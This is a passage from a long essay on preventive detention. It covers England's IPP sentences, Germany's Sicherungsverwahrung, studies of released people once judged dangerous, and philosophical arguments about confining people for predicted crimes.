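The Parole Board considered his case repeatedly over the next twenty years. It released him in late December 2023, but he was back in prison by March 2024. The mistake was discovered in April 2026, when Baxter Jephcott, a recently qualified solicitor, was preparing for the prisoner's next review, his twelfth according to *Court quashes unlawful IPP sentence* (Solicitors Journal, 2026). On 21 August the Court of Appeal called the appeal "unanswerable" and replaced the IPP with an extended sentence of five years in custody and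 two on licence, which had expired long before.

Haycock had spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he would have under a correct sentence, assuming release after two and a half years, when he would first have become eligible. If the authorities had refused to release him until he was entitled to it after five years, the excess would still be about 15 years.

The Board missed the error in its reviews because its task was to decide whether he was safe to release, which does not require checking whether the original sentence was lawful. No5's *Philip Rule succeeds in appeal to quash unlawful IPP* (2015) describes an earlier case, in which a man received an IPP for an offence committed before the 2003 Act's scheme came into force. His lawyers, the judge, prison staff and the Parole Board all failed to notice the error for more than eight years. In Haycock's case the Court of Appeal said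 it had no means of finding unlawful sentences if the prisoner never appealed, and that a system was urgently needed to identify those prisoners and tell them they can get advice. It also warned that many of their sentences would turn out to be lawful.

### Jay Davis and the risk a young man will pose later

Haycock's appeal was about the judge's powers, and the court did not need to decide whether he had ever been dangerous. Two months earlier, in *Davis*, the same court had examined predictions of dangerousness.

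In September 2006 Jay Davis, who was 19, learned that a friend was seeing his former girlfriend. He went to the friend's home and drew a black handgun that fired pellets in front of the friend's mother, but did not point it at her. He had earlier convictions for incidents in which he threatened people with a knife and showed someone a sword, but he had never physically injured anyone. The judge decided that the crime deserved 18 months, half of which Davis would have to serve before he could be considered for release. The judge also found Davis dangerous, which in 2006 made an indeterminate sentence compulsory. Davis's minimum term was nine months, but he first left prison 15 years later.

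The original judge had mentioned Davis's immaturity and medical problems only as reasons to think him dangerous. The Court of Appeal held that these should have counted in his favour. In *Lang*, the court had already told judges that young people change faster than adults, and the original judge had given no reason to think Davis would not grow out of his behaviour.

Imprisonment for public protection (IPP) adds nothing to a fixed sentence until the fixed sentence would have ended, so the judge needs to predict how dangerous the offender will be then. A judge who correctly assesses an impulsive teenager's present risk can still be wrong to give him an indeterminate sentence, because he may be less impulsive by that time. This problem is separate from the conflict that arises when youth makes an offender less to blame but raises his risk score.

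The court heard five other cases with Davis's. Jerry Tolbert was 14 when he used an imitation gun to rob a 19-year-old of a phone. The recorder applied the adult presumption of dangerousness, and seems to have realised only after passing sentence that Tolbert was 15. Dawayne McLaren's judge sentenced him five weeks after the 2008 change and gave no sign of knowing that an IPP was no longer compulsory. The court quashed five of the six sentences and adjourned the other case for psychiatric evidence.

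Tolbert committed another robbery after his first release, and a court sent him back to prison for six and a half years. The Court of Appeal declined to treat this as proof that the recorder was right, because a sentence with no end in sight can demoralise a prisoner and may itself make him more likely to offend. "We can never know how things would have turned out", it wrote, if the judges had sentenced these men differently. An indeterminate sentence may hide false positives and, if the court is right about demoralisation, may also turn some harmless people into reoffenders, whose crimes will then count as evidence that the prediction was correct.

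The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has relied on *Davis* to send further cases back to court. Its *CCRC refers cases of two men, given IPP sentences* (2026) describes one of them, that of Christopher Brown, who was 18 when he set fire to two wheelie bins and was still in prison twenty years later. *CCRC refers another three indeterminate sentences (IPP and DPP)* (2026) reports that by August the Commission had referred 14 IPP cases during the year and was reviewing 200 more. Some cases involve more serious offending. Marlon Chen, whose original crime was possessing a firearm with intent to endanger life, left prison in 2020 and went back in 2022 after committing further firearms offences.

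### The promise to end the sentence

On 30 June 2026, 856 people serving IPP sentences had never been released, according to Ministry of Justice figures reported by Nation.Cymru. Of these, 851 had passed their tariff, and eight in ten had passed it by at least ten years. Another 1,415 were back in prison after recall.

On 30 August the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end the sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) during the current Parliament. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026) contrasts IPP prisoners, who have served their minimum terms many times over, with recently convicted offenders whom the government plans to release early to relieve overcrowding. The Howard League, a penal reform charity, welcomed the decision as "long overdue". In September the Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, told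 MPs that legislation would come "soon", but by early October the government had apparently not published a bill. It has not yet explained how the sentences would end. Parliament could give each prisoner a release date or, as the House of Commons Justice Committee recommended in 2022, have judges resentence them all.

The Conservatives object that the Parole Board has already reviewed these people's cases and refused to free them. London Loves Business' *Fears as hundreds of sex offenders to be 'let loose'* reports Nick Timothy's warning that the plan could release up to 700 dangerous sex offenders. Of the 700, 379 had never left prison and 321 had returned after committing new offences or breaking the conditions of their release.

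The Board's refusals are evidence of dangerousness, because it has released thousands of IPP prisoners and those it keeps turning down are probably more dangerous on average. But a refusal means only that the Board was not satisfied that a prisoner was safe, and it could decide that about someone who would probably never offend again. The figure for returned prisoners also includes both people who committed new crimes and people who broke a rule. Officials recalled Tracey Connelly, who received an IPP over the death of her baby son, because she had not disclosed an online relationship.

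The Conservative argument also has the parity problem that Mayson found in bail law. Some men serving fixed sentences for robbery or assault are surely as dangerous as some men on IPPs, yet the state releases them on a set date. If danger alone justified holding the IPP prisoners, it would justify holding the others too. Timothy could answer that only the IPP prisoners received a sentence that allows it. That answer is weaker for prisoners whose judges had to impose an IPP under a presumption that Parliament repealed in 2008.

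### Germany's separate confinement

German law separates punishment from prevention. A court gives an offender a fixed prison term that matches his guilt. If he has a serious enough record and the court thinks he will remain dangerous, it can also order *Sicherungsverwahrung*, preventive detention that begins when the prison term ends. The Nazi government introduced it in 1933, and West Germany kept it.

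Germany's legal separation of preventive detention from punishment once made little difference in practice. In 1986 a court sentenced a man known as M. to five years for attempted murder and robbery and ordered preventive detention to follow. The law then limited a first period of preventive detention to ten years. In 1998 the German parliament removed the limit, including for people already detained, and the authorities kept M. in detention after his ten years ended in 2001.

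Germany argued that it had not increased his punishment because preventive detention was not punishment. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights examined the conditions of his detention. Detainees were held in separate wings of ordinary prisons, with small privileges such as wearing their own clothes, and the state offered them little special help to become less dangerous. The court concluded that preventive detention was a penalty, so extending it retrospectively was unlawful. It also held that his detention after the first ten years was no longer sufficiently connected to his conviction, because the court that convicted him could have ordered only ten.

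The European judges gave more weight to how the state actually treated the detainee than the U.S. Supreme Court had in *Hendricks*.

In May 2011 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the country's whole scheme of preventive detention unconstitutional, but left the rules in force until 2013 so that parliament could replace them. The court reasoned that people in preventive detention are held only to protect others, not as punishment for their guilt, so the state may detain them only if their life there differs clearly from life in prison. It required intensive individual treatment, separate buildings or units, regular review, and treatment during the prison sentence to try to make later detention unnecessary.

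| | English IPP | German preventive detention since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the preventive part | After the tariff, within the same sentence | After the full prison term, as a separate measure |
| Conditions | Ordinary prison | Clearly better than prison, with treatment |
| Review | At least every two years | At least every year, and every nine months after ten years |
| If the state fails to offer suitable treatment | The prisoner may receive compensation | A court sets a deadline of up to six months, then must order supervised release |
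| If it is unclear whether he is dangerous | He stays | After ten years he goes free, unless a court finds a danger of serious physical or psychological harm to victims |

Unlike the English rules, the German rules put pressure on the state rather than the prisoner. Under them, the shortage of courses would have been a reason to release James, Wells and Lee. Germany also uses preventive detention much less, with roughly 600 people detained in recent years despite its larger population. But the detention can still last for life. In *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the European Court accepted the detention of a man in one of the new centres. He had killed a woman when he was 19 and had finished his ten-year sentence. The court relied on his mental disorder and the treatment he was offered.

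### Disguised prevention or deserved punishment?

Robinson argued in *Punishing Dangerousness* that if legislatures stopped presenting prevention as punishment, they would have to review each detention regularly, hold people in non-punitive conditions, and release them once they were no longer dangerous.

The IPP supports his argument only in part. Its preventive purpose was largely open, since the judge said in court that nine months of Davis's sentence were for punishment and anything more was for public protection. Davis still spent the following fourteen years in prison, and his release depended on persuading the Parole Board. Germany, too, openly called M.'s detention preventive while keeping him in a prison wing. Honest labels did not produce decent treatment in either country, and Germany improved its system only when judges attached specific duties to preventive detention.

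In a 2011 article, *Lifting the Cloak*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak answered Robinson by questioning the assumption that preventive detention cannot be deserved. The criminal law already punishes people for creating risks, such as drunk drivers who hit nobody and people who possess weapons they have not used. Husak thought the state might justly punish someone for being dangerous if he is responsible for it. An attraction of this view is that the state would have to give him a criminal trial first.

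Whether these sentences are fair depends largely on whether people are responsible for their dangerous tendencies. A man who keeps going out armed and drunk after several fights has chosen to remain a threat. That is harder to say of a 19-year-old with ADHD and a drug problem. The state also cannot fairly blame a prisoner for failing to reform while it keeps him waiting for the course meant to reform him.

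Even when someone is responsible, deserved punishment must have a limit. Davis's most serious crime deserved 18 months, and it is hard to see how a tendency to commit such crimes could deserve another 14 years. Husak's argument might justify adding a fixed period to some sentences, but the legislature would have to decide how much extra time a dangerous person deserves, and the 2003 Act set no limit on that part of the sentence.

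## What people judged dangerous did when they were released

States rarely release people they judge dangerous, so they rarely learn whether those judgments were right. The best available test comes from court rulings that forced a state to release people it had insisted on holding. Judges ordered these releases because the state had used an unlawful procedure, so the people released weren't chosen for seeming safer than the rest.

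### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a sentence of up to three years for assault when New York moved him to Dannemora, a prison-service hospital for mentally ill convicts. His sentence ended in December 1961, but the state kept him there because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection of the law because other people facing commitment could ask for a jury and he could not. A jury then decided that he did not need to be in a hospital. He went free in May 1966 and died of epileptic seizures a few weeks later.

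The ruling covered everyone New York was holding in the same way. From March 1966 the state moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 civil ones, whose staff were afraid of them. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that after a year the civil hospitals had released more than 200 of them and certified only seven as too dangerous to keep.

*Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, by the sociologist Henry Steadman, reports what happened to a sample of 246 patients over about four years. Steadman and his colleagues, including Joseph Cocozza, sampled all 47 women and a random fifth of the men. One in five patients in the sample had some record of assault, usually inside a hospital. The hospitals released 121 of the sample, who spent an average of 28 months in the community. Police arrested 21 and courts convicted nine. Only three of the convictions were for felonies: grand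 larceny, possession of a dangerous weapon and robbery.

The psychiatrists' judgment had some predictive value. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6% of that group had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. But the men they approved were about ten years older, which may account for much of the difference. Steadman also had little success in identifying the dangerous minority. The 26 patients who went back to a secure hospital were younger than the rest and had worse criminal records, but over 90% of the patients with the worst records never went back.

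The patients' age also limits what the episode can show about other people. The Baxstrom patients were on average in their late forties and had spent 14 years in secure hospitals. About half were still in civil hospitals when the study ended, so it could not really show whether they would be dangerous if free. Steadman did not think his results justified closing secure hospitals, and he pointed out that defendants then entering New York's system were 30 on average.

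A federal court forced a similar release in Pennsylvania five years later. After *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), 586 patients left a maximum-security hospital, although nobody had officially declared them cured. Thornberry and Jacoby, in *The Criminally Insane*, traced them through hospital records, police records and interviews. In a 1981 review of research on predicting violence, the psychologist John Monahan reported their finding that about 14% of the patients injured somebody within four years.

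Some groups have done worse. *Court-mandated community outpatient treatment for persons found not guilty* followed 79 severely ill people acquitted by reason of insanity and living in the community under compulsory treatment. Police arrested 18 of them (23%) for violent crimes within five years, even though officials readily revoked their release when they expected trouble. The state had not opposed these patients' release, so if anything they should have been safer than people freed against its wishes.

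### Psychiatrists in Texas death penalty trials

In 1978 Thomas Barefoot shot and killed a police officer in Texas. The jury could sentence him to death only if it found that he would probably commit more violent crimes and be "a continuing threat to society". Two psychiatrists testified that he would, though neither had examined him. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

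When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the American Psychiatric Association filed a brief opposing its own members' testimony. The association argued that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times out of three. That estimate came from Monahan's review, which drew on the Baxstrom and Dixon follow-up studies.

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court voted six to three to allow the testimony. Justice Byron White observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were "always wrong with respect to future dangerousness, only most of the time". He trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose weak predictions. White was partly right, because a forecast that comes true one time in three can still be informative if most murderers pose a much lower risk. But a doctor had given the jurors a figure of "one hundred percent", not one in three, and Justice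 Harry Blackmun, dissenting, doubted that cross-examination could undo its effect.

Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody can check the prediction about him, but researchers have checked others. In 1989 James Marquart, Sheldon Ekland-Olson and Jonathan Sorensen compared 107 murderers who had received life sentences in capital trials with 92 prisoners who had left Texas's death row when their sentences were reduced. The two groups had similar records of serious violence in prison, so the juries' findings of danger had done little to identify the more violent prisoners. In 2004 the Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners facing execution, looked at 155 people whom prosecution experts had called a future danger. Eight of them (5%) had seriously assaulted someone in prison, and 31 had no disciplinary record at all.

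Many of those 155 had lived on death row, where prisoners have few chances to hurt anyone. Jurors also had to consider more than behaviour in prison, because Texas could then parole a murderer with a life sentence. Since 2005 the alternative to execution in Texas has been life without parole, so violence in prison is now the right thing to measure, and the experts predicted it very badly.

### The California study

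No court has ordered a mass release of people held under the SVP laws. California came closest, by accident, to testing what they would do if released. Until 2006 it committed people for only two years at a time, and then had to persuade evaluators, a judge and a jury again. Some men left the system during this process.

Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at Atascadero State Hospital, and Kabe Russell, a social worker, began to follow men who had left the hospital with little or no treatment, to compare them with men who completed treatment. Lave and Zimring (2018), in *Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators*, reconstructed the study from memos, emails and court testimony. Padilla found good records for 93 of 121 untreated or barely treated men. He checked a police database, the sex offender register and local prosecutors' files, and he did not count time the men had spent back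 in custody.

Over an average of about 4.7 years in the community, six of the 93 men (6.5%) were arrested for a new sex crime involving contact with a victim. The group's average score on Static-99 was 6, which at the time implied that 36%, or about 33 men, would be convicted of a new sexual offence within five years. Padilla later testified that he had expected a similar figure.

The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The 28 men whose conduct after release was poorly recorded might have behaved worse than the rest. But even if police had arrested all 28 for a sex crime, the rate for all 121 men would have been 28%, still below the forecast.

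In 2006 a public defender called Padilla as a witness, although California's Department of Mental Health objected. The hospital then stopped the study, and a new manager accused the two researchers of obtaining criminal records illegally. An independent investigator cleared them in May 2007. A month later the hospital ended the project anyway and barred Padilla from using his data, and the paper files were destroyed. The manager's stated reason was that the research needed separate approval from the state's justice department, but Lave and Zimring found no such requirement in the order he cited.

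They suspect that officials suppressed the study because it threatened the legal basis of a programme costing $147 million a year, though they concede not knowing the motive. When they finally obtained the data files, Padilla said someone had tampered with them, and he died in 2013 before he could help repair them. The 6.5% figure therefore rests on his testimony and memos, and nobody can now reanalyse the data. Its credibility depends a good deal on whether other states found something similar.

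### Florida and other states

Most of them did. Each study below followed people whom experts or officials had put forward for commitment and who later went free.

| State | Number of people | Follow-up | New sexual offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 93 | 4.7 years on average | 6.5% arrested |
| Florida | 710 | Up to 14 years | 10% charged |
| Minnesota | 161 | 4 years | 6.5% convicted |
| New Jersey | 102 | 6.5 years on average | 10.5% convicted |
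| Washington | 135 | 6 years | 23% convicted of a felony |

Age probably explains part of why Washington's figure is higher than Padilla's. Nearly two-thirds of the Washington group were under 40, while Padilla's men were about 50 on average. In Washington, courts convicted 39% of those aged 18 to 29 of a new sex felony and none of those aged 50 or over. Lave and Zimring conclude that the two studies are perfectly consistent once age is taken into account, but that is too strong. Only 16 of the Washington men were 50 or over, and a group that small could easily have no convictions by chance. Men in their forties were also convicted more often (29%) than men in their thirties (18%). If half of Padilla's men were in their forties and the rest were older, about 15% of the whole group would have been convicted at Washington's rates, more than twice what he found.

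The largest study, *A Study of the Efficacy of the Sexually Violent Predator Act* (Montaldi, 2015), reported preliminary results for 710 people whom Florida's state psychologists had recommended for commitment between 1999 and early 2013. Of these, 610 were never committed, mostly because prosecutors dropped their cases, and 100 were committed and later released. Prosecutors charged 71 of the 710 with a new sex-related offence, and courts convicted 32 of a felony sex offence. Of the 83 released directly from prison because no prosecutor filed a petition, 17% faced a new charge. They were the youngest group and had mostly been free the longest.

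Montaldi's figures also bear on which Static-99R norms an evaluator should use. The largest group in his study, 366 people whom the state detained but never took to trial, averaged a score of 5.1. For a score of 5, the high-risk norms predict that 25% will reoffend sexually within five years, compared with 11% under the norms for routine prisoners. Just under 11% of the 366 faced a new sex-related charge, most of them after more than five years of freedom. An evaluator who used the high-risk norms for these people would have more than doubled their apparent risk.

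Florida's experts appear to have had some skill at telling unusually dangerous offenders from average ones, although Montaldi concluded that they had failed to do so. By his own counts, about 4.4% of the 30,094 people they screened and did not recommend later faced a new sex-related charge, compared with 10% of those they did recommend. As in New York, the experts had identified a higher-risk group but greatly overestimated its risk.

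### What the records miss

All these figures count only crimes that the authorities discovered, so they may miss some reoffenders. In 2013 only about a third of rapes and sexual assaults in the United States were reported to the police. Montaldi replies that a released man needs to be caught only once to count as a reoffender, and that men with several convictions have already shown that they get caught.

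His reply works well for men who offend often but badly for those who offend once. Suppose each offence has a one-in-five chance of leading to a charge. A man who commits five offences then has about a 67% chance of facing at least one charge, while a man who commits one has a 20% chance. If 10% of a group face charges, the true share of reoffenders would be about 15% if each committed five offences and 50% if each committed one. Nobody knows where the true share falls between these figures, so the studies cannot prove that the real risk was low.

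Conviction records can still show that the forecasts were wrong, because Static-99 predicts convictions and so also leaves out undetected crimes. Montaldi describes colleagues who relied on the scale's rates when they were high and then, when studies found low rates, objected that conviction records miss most offences. This was inconsistent, because the same objection applies to the scale's rates.

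Treatment probably doesn't explain the low rates in California and Florida, since most of the people in both studies had received little or none. Supervision matters more. Padilla called it "really a great deterrent" and wanted to compare people only after it had ended. Montaldi cites figures from Texas on men who went free although an evaluator had recommended committing them. After nearly five years, 7.5% of the unsupervised men had a new sex-related charge or conviction, compared with 0.8% of the supervised men. Officials may have chosen whom to supervise, so supervision may not account for the whole difference. Where supervision does reduce offending, a low rate is a reason to supervise people after release, but it doesn't prove that they would have been harmless without supervision.

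In the SVP studies, unlike the Baxstrom study, somebody chose who got out, which is an important weakness. A California jury that refused to recommit a man may have noticed something reassuring that his score didn't reflect. The released men in Padilla's study had the same average age and Static-99 score as those who stayed, which makes a large difference in risk less likely. Montaldi says prosecutors in Florida dropped cases for practical reasons such as missing witnesses. But they may also have fought hardest to keep the men who frightened them most.

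### The people who should not have been freed

In 2013 the *Sun Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper, traced what happened to everyone the state had screened under its SVP law and found 594 men who had been released and then convicted of another sex crime. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Sex Predators Unleashed*, these men had molested more than 460 children, raped 121 women and killed 14 people, and some had found a new victim on the day they left prison. WUSF's *FL Law Fails to Protect Against Sex Offenders* (2013) linked these findings to the murder that summer of eight-year-old Cherish Perrywinkle. Evaluators had twice decided that the man accused of killing her did not meet the test for commitment.

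Critics could also point out that Florida had become much less cautious. FlaglerLive reported that the state's recommendations for commitment fell from 228 in 2000 to 19 in 2012, partly because its psychologists had lost faith in Static-99 after an early follow-up found that only five of 140 conditionally released men had committed another sex offence. After the newspaper's series, Florida tightened its screening and tripled the number of people it recommended, and Montaldi, the head of the programme, resigned. His study is therefore partly a defence of his own work.

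By his figures, these men would have been hard to pick out. The experts had not recommended commitment for 562 of the 594, and the killers were about one in 2,300 of everyone screened. To be sure of stopping all 562, Florida would have had to confine everyone the experts had passed over, which meant more than 50 other people for each of them. Relying on high scores would not have solved the problem either, because in the sample used to develop Static-99, three-quarters of the men who reoffended had scored below the high-risk range. No such law could prevent most sexual offences, because about 95% of the people arrested for rape or child molestation in New York between 1986 and 2006 had no earlier arrest for a sex crime.

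Few of the people Montaldi and his colleagues passed over reoffended, and he takes this as strong evidence that they rarely missed anyone who met the legal test. The evidence is weak, because the base rate was so low that almost any method of choosing would have looked accurate. Some of the 562 may well have had histories that should have worried a careful evaluator.

Court-ordered changes have also had terrible results. Kenneth McDuff left death row in Texas after the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in 1972. The state paroled him in 1989, and he then murdered several women. An average over hundreds of releases does not comfort the victims' families or justify a parole board in ignoring what it knows about one man.

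Some grave crimes might have been prevented without longer confinement. The Treatment Advocacy Center's *Treat or Repeat* (2023) describes Jeanette Harper, who had schizophrenia and killed a stranger in West Virginia. After an insanity verdict, she spent less than three years in hospital and was then monitored for one year. Three years after the monitoring stopped, she killed a woman who had given her shelter. The centre, which campaigns for more treatment of severe mental illness, contrasts her with a man in Maine who killed his brother during a psychotic episode. Nine years later he was living in a supervised flat, taking his medication and holding a job. Two cases prove little, but the obvious failure in Harper's case was that the state stopped monitoring her.

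### How dangerous were they?

In most of these studies, between about 5% and 25% of the people judged dangerous had a recorded offence of the kind the authorities feared, usually within four to six years. Even among the youngest men in Washington, the rate was 39%, which is below "more likely than not". Some of the true rates could be above half if undetected crimes were counted, but a state that relies on that possibility is confining people for crimes that nobody has shown they would commit.

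People can still disagree about detention at rates like these. By Kaplan's formula, confining everyone in a group with a 10% risk makes sense only if a wrongful release is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful detention. At 25%, it has to be more than three times as bad. Someone thinking of a murdered child may accept either ratio for a short detention, but both are much harder to accept for detention until death, especially as the detainee's risk is probably falling over time.

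Lave and Zimring therefore want states to prove at regular intervals that each person they hold is still dangerous. California used to do this every two years, but since 2006 its commitments have had no fixed term, so people can no longer get out the way Padilla's 93 men did.

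## Objections from free choice and the presumption of innocence

Opponents of preventive detention often argue both that the prediction is probably inaccurate and that detention would be wrong even if the prediction were accurate, because the person has not committed the crime and could still decide against it. Better forecasting would answer only the first objection, and the follow-up studies of released patients and prisoners are relevant only to that objection.

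### Confining people who would have done no harm

In 1972 von Hirsch assessed preventive detention by imagining a system much better than any real one. A court could hold an offender after his sentence if a test showed that he would probably commit a serious crime. The law would define the danger precisely, and researchers would keep checking the test. The offender would have a full hearing, with a lawyer and expert witnesses at the state's expense, and if detained would live somewhere as pleasant as confinement allows. Von Hirsch still rejected the system because the test would pick out many harmless people, since serious crime is rare.

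Von Hirsch compared confining people wrongly predicted to be dangerous with convicting the innocent. Courts could convict more guilty people by lowering the standard of proof, but he thought this unacceptable if it meant convicting materially more innocent people, whatever the balance of harms and benefits. He then considered a man who has served the maximum sentence for robbery. Everyone would object if the state kept him in prison for a past murder he did not commit. Von Hirsch asked why anyone should be more willing to keep him there to prevent a future murder he would never commit. The man loses the same liberty and suffers much the same stigma, and he has more difficulty defending himself because he cannot offer an alibi for a crime that has not happened.

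Criminal trials convict some innocent people too. Von Hirsch replied, following Laurence Tribe, that proof beyond reasonable doubt comes as close to certainty as human knowledge allows, so a court that requires it takes no deliberate risk with an innocent person's liberty. This is not quite convincing, because governments continue to hold trials knowing that some innocent people will be convicted. Von Hirsch was also willing to accept, for the sake of argument, that the problem would be solved if predictions were wrong no more often than trials. His objection is therefore to the rate of error, although he presents it as absolute. It still succeeds against real predictions of violence, since the index he discussed would have wrongly flagged far more people than it correctly identified.

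Meyerson adds that trials and forecasts rely on different kinds of evidence. She borrows an example in which 25 prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard, and the only witness is too far away to tell them apart. Any prisoner chosen at random is 96% likely to be guilty, but hardly anyone would convict him on that figure alone. One new fact, such as a footprint in the shed, could reduce the probability almost to zero. Courts refuse to convict people merely for belonging to a group, however high the figure, whereas a forecast always depends on what similar people have done. The example undermines the claim that preventive detention involves only the kind of risk that criminal courts already accept. Like the case of Mrs Smith and the taxi, however, it does not make group rates useless to a judge assessing risk.

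### Victims of mistaken release

Some defenders of detention accept that it will confine harmless people but argue that mistaken releases are worse. Alexander Brooks defended the SVP laws this way. David Boerner, defending Washington's version, compared the choice to triage, in which a doctor who cannot prevent all suffering tries to minimise it. He thought the law would cause less pain in total than any alternative, even counting the pain of people committed by mistake.

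Meyerson objects that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. She says a court does an injustice to any innocent person it convicts, but if it acquits a guilty man who later attacks someone, it has not done the victim an injustice. She reasons that a state's duty not to violate people's rights is stricter than its duty to protect them from each other. She uses Philippa Foot's example of a runaway tram to explain why detention should not be compared to triage. The tram's driver must steer towards either five workers or one, and he should choose the one because he will break the same duty either way. A state deciding whether to detain someone faces a choice between two different duties, because it must either take the person's liberty itself or fail to stop a crime that the person commits. Meyerson concludes that the state may not simply add up the suffering on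 each side.

The state also has a duty to protect potential victims. If police know that a man is about to kill his former partner and do nothing, they wrong her too. The European Court of Human Rights recognised this duty in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which requires authorities to take reasonable steps when they know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. But the duty offers little support for detaining a man who has a 10% chance of attacking some unknown person within five years. Reasonable steps may also fall well short of detention.

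Meyerson would allow preventive detention if the person is very likely to cause grave harm in the near future and the state proves this by at least clear and convincing evidence. She rejects von Hirsch's suggestion that a state may confine only people who would in fact offend, because nobody can identify them with certainty. She also discusses a stricter proposal by Grant Morris for mentally ill people, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of a 90% chance of violence or serious self-harm within six months. Even then, up to one in ten of the people detained would have harmed nobody. Meyerson's position therefore looks more like a very high threshold than a refusal to weigh mistaken detention against mistaken release. It would still exclude nearly all the detention that researchers have been able to check, because the recorded reoffending rates were far too low.

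She does not apply this threshold to every restriction. A compulsory retirement age for airline pilots is unfair to pilots who still have excellent eyesight, but a government can justify it by weighing ordinary costs and benefits. She demands more when the restriction takes away a basic liberty, when it falls on a group the public already fears or despises, or when it depends on predicting a choice the person could make differently.

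### The argument from free choice

The last of these reasons is the basis of a separate argument, which does not depend on how often predictions fail:

1. A responsible adult can still decide not to commit a crime, even if he is likely to commit it.
2. The state must treat people who can make this decision as able to make it.
3. Confining someone because of a forecast about his choices denies that he is able to make it.
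4. The state may therefore not confine a responsible adult because of such a forecast.

Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, identifies two usual justifications for confining dangerous people: they have culpably committed a crime, or they are not responsible for the danger they present. Neither justifies further confining a responsible man who has served his sentence. *Fear of Danger, Flight from Culpability* (1998) argues that limiting confinement to these two grounds protects everyone's liberty, including that of people who will never face detention. Antony Duff argues that citizens owe each other some trust that they will obey the law, and that the state should not withdraw this trust from someone who has done nothing to lose it.

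One can accept the first premise without settling whether people have free will. The legal scholar Herbert Packer, whom von Hirsch quotes, argued that the law should proceed as if people choose their conduct because this limits how far the state can intrude on their lives. An accurate prediction does not disprove the premise either. A woman's friends may be sure that she will not abandon her children, even though she could. But the premise is false of someone whose violence results from a severe psychosis, and it is irrelevant to a traveller who may spread an infection without choosing to. It is only partly true of a man who has serious difficulty controlling himself, which *Crane* requires for commitment.

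The second premise is too broad. A bank locks its vault because some customers might steal, but this does not insult them. Ferzan makes the same point with the example of a parent who puts a biscuit jar out of a child's reach. Judges also jail defendants who seem likely to flee, even though fleeing is as much a choice as robbery. Anyone who accepts this kind of detention cannot hold the premise in its strict form.

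A narrower version would let the state guard against bad choices but not take away a responsible person's liberty until he has made one. The legal scholar Michael Corrado defends something close to this. As Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* sets out his principle, the state may use force to control crime by responsible people only through punishment and the threat of it, however dangerous they are. Applied strictly, this would free a man whom everyone expected to commit a massacre the next day. Even Justice Stevens, who dissented in *Salerno*, was willing to consider a short detention in such a case. Morse (2004), in *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, concludes that detention based purely on danger violates fundamental American assumptions about liberty, but he also sets out a case in favour of it. (If the man has already formed a plan and begun to carry it out, the state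 can respond to a choice he has made, which is where Ferzan's own theory of prevention starts.)

The third premise is the weakest. Meyerson borrows Morse's phrase "dangerous animals" to describe how preventive detention treats people, but a judge need not see the robber that way. She may accept that he could stay out of trouble and still refuse to make shop staff bear the risk that he won't. A lender may likewise turn down a man with two unpaid loans while accepting that he could repay a third.

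Detention is much worse than losing a loan. It removes most of a person's harmless choices along with the harmful one, and he may be unable to regain them by behaving well. If a forecast depends on his age and old convictions, as a Static-99R score largely does, nothing he decides now will change it much. A man detained because of threats he made last week has less reason to complain, since he could have chosen not to make them.

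The premise is more convincing if it concerns a person's opportunity to choose rather than his ability to choose. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when the law punishes only voluntary acts, people can plan their lives because they know how to avoid its penalties. Von Hirsch objected that preventive detention removes this security, since a person's liberty then depends on how officials see his tendencies, and he can do little to change their view. This version of the argument does not include the claim that the judge treats anyone as an animal, and it applies to people who would have offended as well as to those who would not.

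Meyerson's version of the objection depends more on forecasts being wrong. She says the threat to autonomy is acute for people who would have chosen not to offend, but may be less worrying for those who would have chosen to. If so, a perfect forecast would remove much of the objection.

### Punishment before the crime

Philosophers have asked what would still be wrong with acting on forecasts if they were certain. In *Time and Punishment* (1992), Christopher New imagined a driver who tells a police officer that he will break the speed limit the next day, somewhere too remote for anyone to stop him or catch him afterwards. The officer is sure beyond reasonable doubt that the driver means it and fines him in advance. New saw nothing wrong with this, because he thought that if the officer has enough proof, it should not matter whether the offence is past or future.

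Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that the driver is still innocent when he pays. Respecting him as a person means leaving him free to change his mind, even if everyone knows that he won't. New's supporters can say that this freedom is worth little if the driver will never use it. But the fine also removes his legal incentive to obey the speed limit, because he has already paid for the offence and can no longer save money by not committing it.

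Preventive detention differs from New's example because, when it works, the crime never happens. If the state locks up the robber and he robs nobody, he is never guilty of the robbery, so even a perfect forecast could not make his confinement a deserved punishment for it. But a state that detains him purely for prevention need not claim he is guilty, so Smilansky's point about innocence does not rule out detaining him.

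Von Hirsch supposed that a test for dangerousness had become as reliable as a criminal trial, and asked why the state should then use it only on convicted offenders instead of testing everyone and confining whoever failed. He rejected this proposal because of Hart's point about planning a life, and because officials could adjust the data or the formula to catch political opponents or an unpopular minority. Few outsiders would understand the method well enough to notice. He then argued that a past conviction makes no difference, because a man who has served his punishment should have the same right to remain free as anyone else.

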